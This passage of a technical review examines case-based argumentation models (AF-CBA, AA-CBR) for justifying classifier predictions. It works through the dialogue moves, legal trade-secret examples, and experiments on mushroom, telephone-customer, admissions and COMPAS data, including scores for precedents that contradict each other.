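| pSubstitutes | MissingPro | A new factor for the outcome is similar to the missing one. | The new factor replaces the missing one. |
| cCancels | MissingPro | The focus case also lacks a factor against the outcome, which makes up for the loss. | Both factors drop out. |
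| cSubstitutes | NewCon | The new factor against the outcome is similar to one that the winner of the precedent overcame. | The new factor replaces the old one. |
| pCancels | NewCon | A new factor for the outcome outweighs the new factor against it. | The precedent gains both factors. |

The proponent's reply must address everything the opponent lists. If two factors are missing, the proponent may substitute for one and cancel the other in a single move.

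The last column defines each reply exactly, as a change that turns the precedent into a slightly different, hypothetical case with the same outcome. For example, someone who accepts that bribery is as bad as deception should also accept that the plaintiff would have won c1 if the defendant had bribed an employee instead of deceiving her.

CATO's methods of downplaying a difference inspired these replies, though CATO has no counterpart to cSubstitutes or cCancels. The substitution rule is also stricter than the ones Mason relied on in his dispute with the distillery. He argued that his security measures could substitute for Bryce's nondisclosure agreement. AF-CBA would not allow this because a substitute must be a factor that the precedent lacked, and Bryce had taken security measures too.

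The game relies on a separate set of definitions, called *sc* for substitution and cancellation, to determine which factors are similar and which outweigh others. Prakken and Ratsma leave these definitions open for others to fill in, which is why they call their model "top-level".

### Why a counterexample needs its own reply

The opponent can also cite a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome. In HYPO, the plaintiff would then distinguish it, but AF-CBA doesn't allow this because a distinction can attack only a precedent with the predicted outcome.

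For a counterexample c, the relevant differences are those that stop c from forcing its own outcome on the focus case:

D(c, f) = (pro(f) ∖ con(c)) ∪ (pro(c) ∖ con(f)).

For c2 and F1, these are the security measures and the information being obtainable elsewhere.

Two precedents with opposite outcomes attack each other unless one's set of relevant differences with the focus case is a proper subset of the other's. In that case, only the precedent with the smaller set attacks. But if both precedents have relevant differences, neither set can contain the other. The differences with c1 are weaknesses of the plaintiff's position in F1 (a helpful factor that is absent and a harmful one that is present), while the differences with c2 are strengths (a helpful factor that is present and a harmful one that is absent). No factor can be both a weakness and a strength, so the two sets share no factors.

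Precedents c1 and c2 therefore attack each other, but the proponent's reply must not be open to attack from the move it answers. So the proponent cannot cite c1 again, or any other precedent that has relevant differences with F1. A precedent with no relevant differences would be allowed, because the empty set is a proper subset of c2's differences. But if the case base contained such a precedent, c1 would not have been a best precedent, and the proponent would have had to open with that precedent instead.

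The proponent has to construct the precedent that the case base lacks. By playing *Transformed(c, c′)*, the proponent claims that the replies to the opponent's distinctions have turned the opening precedent c into a case c′ that has no relevant differences with the focus case. This move attacks every counterexample, and nothing in the framework attacks it.

### The game for F1

The proponent opens by citing c1, the only precedent that the plaintiff won. The opponent has three possible moves, and a winning strategy has to include a reply to each.

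1. **The opponent plays MissingPro: there was no deception in F1.** The proponent plays pSubstitutes. The defendant in F1 bribed an employee, and bribery and deception are both questionable means of obtaining a secret.
2. **The opponent plays NewCon: the product in F1 is reverse-engineerable.** The proponent plays cSubstitutes. The information in c1 was obtainable elsewhere, so outsiders could get hold of it in both cases, and the plaintiff in c1 won anyway.
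3. **The opponent cites c2, which the defendant won.** The proponent plays Transformed. With the first two replies in place, c1 has become a case that forces a win for the plaintiff in F1.

The third reply depends on the first two, which change c1 as follows:

| Stage | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| c1 as the court decided it | deception, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure |
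| after bribery replaces deception | bribery, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosure |
| after reverse-engineerable replaces obtainable elsewhere | bribery, security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosure |

The case in the last row has the same factors as F1. If a court had decided that case for the plaintiff, the a fortiori rule would require the same outcome in F1. The opponent has no moves left on any branch, so the proponent wins.

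The proponent could also answer both distinctions differently. It could answer the missing deception with cCancels, since the information was obtainable elsewhere in c1 but not in F1. It could answer the reverse-engineerable product with pCancels, arguing that the bribe outweighs it. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that this claim could rest on valuing honesty above economic competition. Together, these two replies also turn c1 into a case with F1's factors.

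Mixing the two pairs is less convincing. The proponent could say on one branch that the bribe substitutes for the deception and on another that the same bribe outweighs the reverse engineering. The attack relation allows this because it checks each reply only against the original c1. A judge might object that the plaintiff is counting the bribe twice.

### The version for dimensions

The factor version treats security measures as present in both c1 and F1. With dimensions, we can see that the plaintiff in c1 took better measures than the plaintiff in F1, but told twice as many outsiders.

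| Dimension | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | F1 | F1 compared with c1, for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | yes | no | no | weaker |
| Bribery | no | yes | yes | stronger |
| Security measures | visitors' entry restricted | minimal | access to premises controlled | weaker |
| Obtainable elsewhere | yes | yes | no | stronger |
| Reverse-engineerable | no | no | yes | weaker |
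| Outsiders told | 20 | 5 | 10 | stronger |

*Worse* replaces MissingPro and NewCon. It lists every dimension on which the focus case supports the predicted outcome less strongly than the precedent does. In this example, those are the lack of deception, the poorer security measures and the reverse-engineerable product.

*Compensates* replaces the four replies to distinctions. The proponent claims that some or all of the dimensions on which the focus case is stronger make up for the whole list. In F1 the stronger dimensions are the bribe, the smaller number of outsiders and the fact that the information cannot be obtained elsewhere. Prakken and Ratsma omit the last from their example, but it satisfies their definition.

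The dimension game for F1 has only two branches:

- The proponent cites c1, the opponent plays Worse with the three weaknesses, and the proponent plays Compensates with some or all of the three strengths.
- The proponent cites c1, the opponent cites c2, and the proponent plays Transformed.

Compensates replaces the precedent's values with those of the focus case on every dimension either side has listed. If the proponent lists all three strengths, c1 takes on all six of F1's values. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is crude. The single claim of compensation also leaves out the reasons that the factor version makes explicit. The user learns that three strengths outweigh three weaknesses, but not that the bribe is supposed to stand in for the deception. The set *sc* could contain such reasons, but they would not appear in the move itself.

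The 2022 version treats a factor as a dimension with two values. Prakken's 2020 workshop paper kept factors and dimensions separate, because the absence of a bribe could be neutral rather than favour the defendant. Under the 2020 rules, the smaller number of outsiders could compensate for the poorer security measures, but the bribe could not. The 2022 version lets any strength compensate for any weakness, so it treats the absence of a bribe as better for the defendant than its presence.

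The change also makes almost every precedent with the predicted outcome citable. With dimensions, a precedent is citable if the focus case is at least as strong as the precedent on one of them, so two cases that both lack a bribe meet this condition. Peters and colleagues dropped the requirement in their 2026 version.

The 2026 version also changes how precedents are compared. Suppose a customer has been a member for 20 months and the classifier predicts that he will stay. One past customer who stayed had been a member for 30 months and was otherwise no stronger a candidate for staying. Another who stayed had been a member for 40 months and had also spent more. The first is clearly the closer match, but Prakken and Ratsma's definition makes both of them best precedents. It records each relevant difference together with the precedent's value, so "30 months" and "40 months" are different items,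 and neither customer's set of differences contains the other's. The 2026 version records only the dimension, here length of membership, so only the first customer is a best precedent.

### Why the proponent can always win

Prakken and Ratsma call a framework *explanation complete* if every distinguishing move has at least one reply. They prove that in such a framework, a proponent with a citable precedent has a winning strategy that starts with any best precedent.

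The proof first shows that the replies always produce a precedent with no relevant differences. In the factor version it goes like this:

1. A reply to MissingPro either replaces the missing factors with ones that the focus case has or removes them. Afterwards, every factor for the outcome in the precedent is also in the focus case.
2. A reply to NewCon puts the focus case's new factors against the outcome into the precedent. Afterwards, every factor against the outcome in the focus case is also in the precedent.
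3. These are the two conditions for having no relevant differences, so the changed precedent forces the predicted outcome.

If the opening precedent has relevant differences, the opponent can distinguish it or cite a counterexample. The proponent can reply to every distinction, by assumption, and can answer every counterexample with Transformed, because the first part of the proof guarantees a suitable c′. The framework contains no attacks on these replies, so every branch ends after three moves, with the proponent moving last.

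A framework can always meet the first condition, because a reply may be *empty*. In an empty reply, the proponent names no factors that make up for the differences and claims only that they don't matter. The deceived plaintiff who had disclosed her secret can give only an empty reply to the point about security measures. She has no factor in her favour that the best precedent lacked, and the precedent had no factor against its winner that is absent from her case.

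The same thing happens in Peters and colleagues' example about telephone customers. A classifier predicts that Charlie will stay, and the proponent cites Alice, who did. The company had given Alice a gift but not Charlie, and the two are equal on the other three dimensions. Charlie is not stronger than Alice on any dimension, so the proponent can only make an empty claim of compensation. In the published illustration, the proponent points to Charlie's presence at a recent event, but Alice was there too.

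An empty reply also commits the user to more than a reply that names a factor. In the game for F1, the replies turned c1 into a case with bribery and security measures for the plaintiff and reverse engineering and disclosure for the defendant. This hypothetical precedent forces a win for the plaintiff in eight of the 64 possible fact situations. If the proponent had answered both distinctions with empty replies, c1 would have become a case in which security measures alone defeated all three factors for the defendant. That would force a win for the plaintiff in all 32 situations with security measures. Someone who accepts the empty replies for F1 should also accept the plaintiff's win in the other situations.

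The theorem applies to whichever outcome the classifier predicts. If it had predicted a win for the defendant in F1, the proponent would have cited c2, and the opponent would again have had three moves:

1. **The information in F1 is not obtainable elsewhere.** The proponent can reply that the product is reverse-engineerable, which is similar.
2. **The plaintiff in F1 took security measures.** The only new factor in the defendant's favour is the reverse-engineerable product, which the proponent has just used. The proponent can use it again, claiming that it outweighs the security measures, or give an empty reply.
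3. **The plaintiff won c1.** The proponent replies that the transformed c2 forces a win for the defendant.

So the proponent wins this game too. The plaintiff's side has the better defence, because it can answer each distinction with a different fact, while the defendant's side has to use one fact twice or leave a reply empty. But every win counts the same, and Mason would have won as well by giving an empty reply to the distillery's point about the identical product.

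The second condition, a citable precedent, does rule out some defences. Suppose a classifier predicted a win for the plaintiff in a new case with the same factors as c2. The only factor in the plaintiff's favour would be the bribe, which precedent c1 lacks, so the proponent would have nothing to cite in the factor version. In the dimension version, the proponent can cite c1 and wins.

Whether the proponent can win depends very little on the prediction, so the user has to look at how the proponent won. This affects what the method can show about a classifier.

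### What a win means

**The precedents force the predicted outcome.** The proponent cites a precedent with no relevant differences, so the opponent has nothing to distinguish. If the new case has only deception, security measures and information obtainable elsewhere, and the classifier predicts a win for the plaintiff, the proponent cites c1 and the game ends after one move. The opponent can't cite c2, because c2 has relevant differences with the new case and c1 has none. This trivial winning strategy is the strongest defence the game can produce. The user has to accept only the precedent, the tendencies and the a fortiori rule.

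In an inconsistent case base, precedents may also force the opposite outcome. In the three-case example by Di Florio and colleagues, Case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, and Case 2 forces a win for the defendant. If the classifier predicts a win for the plaintiff, the proponent cites Case 1 and the opponent answers with Case 2. The two cases attack each other because neither has relevant differences with Case 3. The proponent then plays Transformed without changing anything, and wins. If the classifier predicts a win for the defendant, the proponent cites Case 2 and wins in the same way. Both strategies still count as trivial, although the case base supports the two outcomes equally well.

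**The precedents force neither outcome.** F1 is an example. The winning strategy shows what the user must add to the precedents before they force the predicted outcome. For F1, using the substitutions, the user has to accept that

- bribing an employee helps the plaintiff's case as much as deceiving the plaintiff does, and
- a reverse-engineerable product helps the defendant no more than information that is obtainable elsewhere.

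Someone who accepts both has a good reason to decide F1 for the plaintiff, but someone who rejects either can reject the defence, even though the proponent formally won the game. Prakken and Ratsma therefore present the strategy as a way to criticise a prediction as well as to justify it.

**The precedents force only the opposite outcome.** The proponent can still win, but only by relying on a hypothetical precedent that contradicts a real one. Prakken and Ratsma call this a weak justification that at least tells the user the prediction would make the case base inconsistent. They add that guaranteeing the win here requires empty replies.

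Such a win may not look weak, though. Suppose that the case base also contains a case c3, with exactly the same factors as F1, which the defendant won. Then c3 forces a win for the defendant in F1. If the classifier still predicts a win for the plaintiff, the proponent can cite c1 and make the same two substitutions as before, with no empty replies. The opponent has one more counterexample, c3, and the proponent answers it with the same Transformed move that answered c2. The two branches look just alike, even though c2 differs from F1 in two relevant ways and c3 does not differ from it at all. To notice the problem, a user would need to see the relevant differences of each counterexample or be told plainly that the opposite outcome is forced.

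A conflict between the precedents and the classifier doesn't show which is wrong. The classifier may have made a mistake, but the precedents may also be exceptional, or the recorded factors may leave out something that mattered.

### F1 in AA-CBR and in AF-CBA

Prakken and Ratsma took the idea of explaining an outcome by a winning strategy from Čyras and colleagues, and compare the two approaches on F1. They use a 2019 version of AA-CBR in which the outcome of the focus case is given, as it is in their own game. The focus case then enters the debate as an argument with that outcome. Suppose the plaintiff wins F1. If the plaintiff is also the default winner, the tree is the one described earlier, in which F1 disqualifies c2. If the defendant is the default winner, the proponent opens with F1 itself and the opponent has no reply, so the decision in F1 is justified only by itself. Neither tree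 contains c1, the only precedent the plaintiff won.

AF-CBA's tree contains both precedents, the two weaknesses of the plaintiff's position and a reason for discounting each weakness, so a user who disagrees knows which claim to dispute. Prakken and Ratsma also consider their explanation more *contrastive*, meaning that it explains why the case did not receive the other outcome. This is only partly true, because the tree counters c2 with the transformed c1 and omits the two differences that stop c2 from forcing a win for the defendant, namely that there were security measures and that the information is not obtainable elsewhere. HYPO's third step would have included them.

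The two methods differ mostly because AA-CBR ignores the features' tendencies and discards c1 regardless of which side the missing features favour.

AA-CBR also misses contradictions. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues define a case base for AA-CBR as inconsistent only if two cases have identical factors and opposite outcomes. In the example by Di Florio and colleagues, Case 1 and Case 2 contradict each other under the a fortiori rule, but the case base is consistent by this definition. A user who knew of the contradiction might distrust both precedents.

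Users of AA-CBR could supply some of this knowledge themselves. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* describes a general form of the model that takes the order of the cases and the test for irrelevance as inputs. The order could be based on tendencies, but the version that produced the trees for F1 compares only sets of features.

No choice of tendencies works for the bolts and nuts, which fit if both are metric or neither is. AA-CBR, however, predicts all four combinations correctly. With "fit" as the default, it treats a metric bolt alone as an exception, a metric nut alone as another, and the two together as an exception to both.

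Suppose that in AF-CBA "metric" favours a fit for both the bolt and the nut, and that a classifier wrongly predicts that a non-metric bolt and a non-metric nut don't fit. The proponent can cite a non-metric bolt and a metric nut that didn't fit. The new pair has fewer metric parts, so by the a fortiori rule the case against a fit is even stronger. The opponent can cite an earlier non-metric pair that did fit, but the proponent answers with the Transformed move and has a trivial winning strategy for a false prediction.

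## The first test: mushrooms, telephone customers and university admissions

The false prediction about bolts and nuts had a trivial winning strategy. How often wrong predictions get one depends on the data. Prakken and Ratsma measured this in the experiments of *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, which they adapted from Ratsma's 2020 master's thesis, *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation*. They used three public data sets:

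| | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Outcomes | edible or poisonous | stays or leaves | admitted or refused |
| Less common outcome | poisonous, 48% | leaves, 27% | refused, 7.8% |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Continuous features | 0 | 3 | 6 |

### From rows to cases

Each row of a data set became one case. Prakken and Ratsma dropped one mushroom feature, veil type, because it has the same value in every row. The admissions data list each applicant's chance of admission instead of a decision, so Prakken and Ratsma counted a chance of at least 50 per cent as "admitted" and anything lower as "refused". They derived each feature's tendency from its correlation with the outcome.

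Every case then served once as the focus case, with all the others as possible precedents. In most experiments the proponent defended the outcome recorded in the data, and only the last used a classifier's predictions. To see the effect of dataset size, Prakken and Ratsma also ran the experiments on random samples of 500 mushrooms and 500 telephone customers.

One of their examples is a mushroom that a classifier calls poisonous. It shares 17 of its 21 remaining features, including a fishy smell, with a poisonous precedent. The other four differ:

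| Feature | New mushroom | Poisonous precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap shape | knobbed | convex |
| Cap surface | smooth | scaly |
| Stalk colour above the ring | pink | white |
| Habitat | leaves | woods |

According to the correlations, each of the new mushroom's values points to poison at least as strongly as the precedent's value does. The precedent therefore forces the outcome "poisonous". Every edible mushroom in the data has relevant differences from the new one, so the opponent has no counterexample to cite and the game ends after one move.

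The user sees a list of 21 features with no indication of which ones matter. Prakken and Ratsma did not test whether people understand such explanations, but they conclude from this example that the method needs a way to reduce the number of features.

### How often the cases conflict

| | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent cases, all data | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
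| Consistent cases, sample of 500 | 98.6% | 84.2% | not needed |
| Removals that make all the data consistent | 26 | 798 | 16 |

A few exceptional cases cause many of the conflicts. In the admissions data, 101 of the 500 applicants conflict with at least one other, but removing 16 applicants resolves every conflict. *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* (2022) describes removing cases as undesirable and instead changes how precedents are chosen.

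The full telephone data set is much less consistent than the sample. Any two customers who conflict in the sample also conflict in the full data, which include thousands of other customers who may conflict with them too. This makes it hard to compare consistency percentages for data sets of different sizes.

Van Woerkom and colleagues, also using correlations, later found 59.2 per cent of the telephone customers consistent. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to their deletion of duplicate records. But they deleted only 22 cases, and an identical copy of each stayed in the data with the same conflicts. The deletions can't have changed the percentage by as much as half a point, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

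Prakken and Ratsma think the ranking of the three data sets makes sense because customers' preferences vary widely, people who decide on admissions share some values, and mushrooms follow biology. But van Woerkom and colleagues point out that the telephone company is fictional and that the creator of the admissions data described the values as "entered manually with no specific pattern". So the ranking is poor evidence about real customers or admissions offices.

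*Decision making in Dutch administrative law* applies the same measure to 15,843 cases from a Dutch public office, described by 123 dimensions. Although the cases all come from one institution, it finds 45 per cent of them inconsistent, nearly as high a share as among the telephone customers.

### Most cases need no argument

In the full data, most cases had a trivial winning strategy. The table gives the percentage of focus cases with such a strategy, first for the recorded outcome and then for the opposite one. The second figure is also the percentage of inconsistent cases, because a case is inconsistent exactly when a precedent forces the opposite of its outcome.

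| | Recorded outcome | Opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, sample of 500 | 77.0 | 1.4 |
| Mushrooms, all | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| Telephone customers, sample of 500 | 62.2 | 15.8 |
| Telephone customers, all | 91.5 | 51.6 |
| Admissions | 92.0 | 20.2 |

Prakken and Ratsma would prefer fewer trivial wins, because these leave most of the game unused. When all the data are available, only 8.5 per cent of the telephone customers need an argument like the one for the man whose lower monthly charge had to make up for his shorter membership. Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest also showing the user some cases with the opposite outcome and their relevant differences, even where the rules don't require it.

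Users would welcome frequent trivial wins if such wins were rare for wrong outcomes. This is true of the mushroom data, where one precedent is almost always enough to establish the recorded outcome and almost never supports the other. But a decision tree, which people can read, also classified the mushrooms perfectly, so a separate justification is least necessary for this dataset.

In the admissions data, some trivial wins come from contradictory precedents. Prakken and Ratsma give the example of an applicant the classifier predicts will be admitted. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores favour admission.

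| | New applicant | Admitted precedent | Refused counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate entrance test | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| English test | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| University rating | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Statement of purpose | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Letters of recommendation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Undergraduate grades | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Research experience | no | no | no |

The new applicant is at least as strong as the one who was admitted and no stronger than the one who was refused, so the two precedents force opposite outcomes. As with the contradictory trade secrets cases, the proponent can win trivially whichever outcome the classifier predicts.

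### How often the proponent has nothing to offer

Prakken and Ratsma also counted how often the proponent could give only an empty reply. They used the sets of 500 because the full data leave few cases to argue about. A focus case can have several best precedents, so they checked whether none, some or all of these precedents required an empty reply.

| Focus cases | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | Admissions |
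|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial win | 385 | 311 | 460 |
| No best precedent requires an empty reply | 54 | 174 | 39 |
| Some best precedents require one | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| All best precedents require one | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text places the single case in the last row among the telephone customers, but its table lists that case under mushrooms. The table is probably right, because each of its columns adds up to 500.

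Prakken and Ratsma find these numbers encouragingly low, but for the mushrooms, whether the number is low depends on which precedent the proponent cites. In 61 of the 115 games with something to argue about, at least one of the best precedents left the proponent with only an empty reply.

Empty replies were also easy to avoid. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues note in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* that the experiments allowed every compensation. One small advantage could therefore make up for any number of serious weaknesses, and the counts show only that the focus case usually had some advantage to cite.

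### Predictions from actual classifiers

In normal use, the outcome to be defended comes from a classifier and may be wrong. Prakken and Ratsma compared six standard classifiers by splitting each data set into five parts and predicting the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the other four. They measured performance by the weighted F1-score, which averages the F1-scores for the two outcomes and gives more weight to the more common one.

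| Data | Logistic regression | AdaBoost | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.763 | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| Admissions | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.931 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mushrooms | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The researchers left out the mushroom data because the best classifiers made no mistakes on it. For each of the other datasets they used the classifier that performed best, which was logistic regression for the telephone customers and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) for the admissions. Only the random forest is a black box, since people can read the coefficients of a logistic regression.

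The next table gives the percentage of predictions that had a trivial winning strategy.

| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers, sample of 500 | 75.6 | 59.3 |
| Telephone customers, all | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Admissions | 95.1 | 68.8 |

With all the telephone data, predictions with a trivial win are barely more likely to be correct than the classifier's predictions overall. If the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, its predictions with a trivial win are right about 81 per cent of the time.

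The contrast is clearer for the admissions, although it rests on only 32 wrong predictions. A trivial win existed for 445 of the 468 correct predictions and 22 of the wrong ones. So 95 per cent of the predictions with a trivial win were correct, compared with 70 per cent (23 of 33) of those without one. Since about 94 per cent of all predictions were correct, a trivial win gives little extra reason to trust a prediction, but the lack of one is a reason for caution. This fits the tentative finding of a user experiment in *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation* that case-based argumentation might be suitable for monitoring a black-box model.

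Part of the reason why the contrast disappears in the full telephone data is size. A larger case base is more likely to contain a precedent that forces the predicted outcome. Take a customer who stayed, and suppose that one in 200 of the customers who left had no stronger signs of leaving than he does on any dimension. A sample of 500 includes about 135 customers who left, so the chance that at least one of them forces the outcome "leaves" for him is

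1 − (199/200)¹³⁵ ≈ 49%.

The full data include about 1,900 customers who left, which makes it practically certain.

The size of the case base has this effect only when the data contain exceptional cases. Among the mushrooms, the opposite outcome had a trivial win about 1 per cent of the time whether the case base held 500 cases or 8,124, because hardly any poisonous mushroom looks safer than an edible one. But many telephone customers leave despite having good reasons to stay, and many others do the reverse. Each of these exceptions can force the wrong outcome for many other customers.

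The classifier also tends to be wrong about people who resemble those with the opposite outcome, such as a recent customer with high monthly charges who stays anyway. Precedents for the wrong outcome are easiest to find for these people. When Prakken and Ratsma reversed the outcome of every telephone customer, 51.6 per cent of the false outcomes had a trivial win, compared with 93.5 per cent of the classifier's own mistakes.

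When the classifier got a university admission wrong, the precedents seem to have supported its prediction more often than the recorded outcome. For 22 of the 32 misclassified applicants, the precedents forced the outcome it had wrongly predicted. The recorded outcome had a trivial win for 460 applicants. If both experiments used the same case base, the classifier was right about 445 of these, so the other 15 were among the 32 it got wrong.

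Conflicts between precedents were a more useful warning sign than the absence of a trivial win. Logistic regression had an F1-score of 0.891 on the consistent telephone customers and 0.722 on the inconsistent ones. Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest telling the user when a focus case is inconsistent. A program can check whether the precedents force both outcomes even when the true outcome is unknown. On the full telephone data, this warning would apply to many more predictions than the roughly 4 per cent that lack a trivial win.

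### Which precedent to show

The proponent opens with a best precedent and usually has many to choose from. The table gives the average number of best precedents per focus case in the full data, under Prakken and Ratsma's definition and under a stricter one from van Woerkom and colleagues.

| | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakken and Ratsma, all focus cases | 82.4 | 76.7 | 105.9 |
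| Prakken and Ratsma, only cases without a trivial win | 9.1 | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| Van Woerkom and colleagues, all focus cases | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The numbers vary widely, and under the original definition their standard deviation is larger than their average in all three data sets. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the choice of precedent is somewhat arbitrary. When there is a trivial win, every best precedent forces the predicted outcome, so the choice affects only what the user sees. Without a trivial win, the choice can also affect which weaknesses the user has to excuse.

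Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate the problem with three men judged to be at high risk of reoffending. As before, youth and prior offences both favour that judgement.

| | Age | Prior offences |
|---|---|---|
| Focus case | 40 | 2 |
| Precedent p | 20 | 3 |
| Precedent q | 50 | 4 |

The published example gives q only one prior offence, which is a slip, because q would then have no relevant differences with the focus case and would force the outcome. The example works as intended if q has four offences. The man in the focus case is older than p and has fewer offences, so he is a weaker example of high risk than p on both dimensions. He is weaker than q only on offences. Yet both precedents count as best under the original definition, because their numbers of offences differ.

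The stricter definition counts the dimensions on which the focus case is weaker than each precedent and keeps the precedents with the lowest count. Here it keeps only q, because q's count is one and the next lowest is two. Counting also favours a precedent with one relevant difference over a precedent with five other differences, a choice that the 2026 definition by Peters and colleagues leaves open.

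If several precedents have the same count, van Woerkom and colleagues choose the one that has the same value as the focus case on the most dimensions. This tie-break must account for most of the reduction in the table, because more than 90 per cent of the focus cases have a trivial win, and in those cases the best precedents all have a count of zero. The tie-break would rule out the poisonous precedent that shares 17 features with the new mushroom if another precedent shared 18 and also forced the outcome.

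Van Woerkom and colleagues call the definition somewhat ad hoc. It counts only exact matches, so a customer who pays five cents more a month than the focus case scores no higher on that dimension than one who pays $50 more. It also gives every dimension the same weight. A precedent that differs from the new mushroom only in smell ranks no lower than one that differs only in stalk colour, if both differences are relevant or neither is.

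## When precedents contradict each other: weighting them by support

The definitions of a best precedent given so far compare the precedent only with the focus case. Peters and colleagues add a second criterion, *authoritativeness*, which is the support that the precedent has from the rest of the case base. They proposed it in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, where they tested it on three data sets, and they extended the tests to six data sets in 2023.

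### Where contradictions come from

Some contradictions arise because the people who label the data disagree or make mistakes. Others come from missing information. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, give an example from US court decisions on whether the police had enough suspicion of drug offences to keep a driver at the roadside. Some courts found enough suspicion when the only recorded factor was "vehicle contents suggest drugs". Others found too little even though that factor and several more against the driver were recorded.

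The judgments explain the difference. In the first group the factor stood for a strong smell of marijuana or white powder on the driver, and in the second for a faint odour or some syringes. Splitting the factor in two would probably remove these contradictions, but it would not help with borderline cases, which the same judge may decide differently on different days.

Precedents can also contradict each other because some cases are real exceptions, like that of a 49-year-old woman in the COMPAS data, which contradicted thousands of others. Such a case may be recorded correctly, but a program given only features and outcomes can't distinguish it from a clerk's mistake.

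### Four scores

To score a precedent c, Peters and colleagues look at all the cases that are at least as strong as c for the outcome c received. Under the a fortiori rule, all of them should have that outcome. Let nₐ be the number that do, including c itself, and n_d the number that don't. With N cases in the case base, the four scores are

- relative: nₐ / (nₐ + n_d)
- absolute: nₐ / N
- product: relative × absolute
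- harmonic: (1 + β²) × relative × absolute / (β² × relative + absolute).

The parameter β sets the importance of one measure relative to the other. The researchers got their best results with β = 1, which simplifies the harmonic score to 2nₐ / (nₐ + n_d + N).

Their first example has four telephone customers who differ only in how often they logged in to their online profiles. More logins favour staying.

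| Customer | Logins | Outcome | nₐ | n_d | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 | left | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | stayed | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Customer 3 left despite logging in five times. Customers 1 and 2 had even less reason to stay and also left, but customer 4, whose record was identical to customer 3's, stayed. Three of the four customers, including customer 3, therefore left, which gives customer 3 a relative score of 0.75.

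Peters and colleagues say customers 1 and 2 should arguably score higher than customer 3, because nothing contradicts them. Only the relative score ranks them this way. Peters and colleagues include the absolute score because they think obscure cases should have less authority than common ones. In their second example, with seven customers, a customer who left after no logins has three cases that agree and none that disagree. A customer who left after two logins has five that agree and one that disagrees. The relative score is higher for the first (1 against 0.83), but the harmonic score is higher for the second (0.77 against 0.60).

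The absolute score is a poor measure of how common a case is, though. It counts every case with the same outcome that is at least as strong for that outcome, even if the two cases have little in common. The weaker a case is for its outcome, the more cases count towards its score, so surprising exceptions score highest.

The woman's case in the COMPAS data applies to 4,996 of the 5,873 people, and about 2,700 of those 4,996 reoffended. This gives her a relative score of 0.54, an absolute score of 0.46 and a harmonic score of 0.50. A precedent with 100 agreeing cases and no disagreeing ones would have a relative score of 1 but a harmonic score of only 0.03. The harmonic score, which Peters and colleagues recommend, thus ranks an exception that conflicts with thousands of cases far above a precedent that nothing contradicts.

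### Which precedents the proponent may cite

Under the new definition, a precedent is ruled out as a best precedent only if another precedent with the same outcome has at least as high a score and its relevant differences are a proper subset of the first precedent's.

Suppose a classifier predicts that a new customer with five logins will leave. Customer 3 forces that outcome, while customers 1 and 2 each have a relevant difference from the new customer, the number of logins. Without scores, the proponent has to cite customer 3. With the relative score, the proponent may also cite customer 1 or 2, but then has to argue that the five logins don't matter. With the harmonic score, customer 3 is the only best precedent, as it is without scores.

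Customer 3 remains citable under every score, because no set is smaller than the empty set. The definition can add best precedents but cannot remove any.

### The test on six data sets

Peters and colleagues used each case in turn as the focus case and derived the tendencies from correlations. They counted *inconsistent forcings*, in which a precedent forces the opposite of the focus case's outcome. The table compares the original method with the harmonic score.

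| Data | Cases | Inconsistent forcings, original | Inconsistent forcings, harmonic | Best precedents per case, original | Best precedents per case, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 500 | 496 | 0 | 105.7 | 106.0 |
| Telephone customers | 7,032 | 19,484 | 4 | 33.7 | 43.3 |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 6,000 | 62,600 | 16 | 29.0 | 44.2 |
| Missed medical appointments | 6,000 | 333,584 | 0 | 236.0 | 246.6 |
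| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6,000 | 492,176 | 0 | 284.4 | 286.8 |
| Online payment fraud | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 68.0 |

When two cases conflict, each forces the wrong outcome for the other, so the COMPAS figure represents about 246,000 conflicting pairs. Removing 1,268 of the 6,000 people would resolve all these conflicts, on average nearly 200 pairs per person removed.

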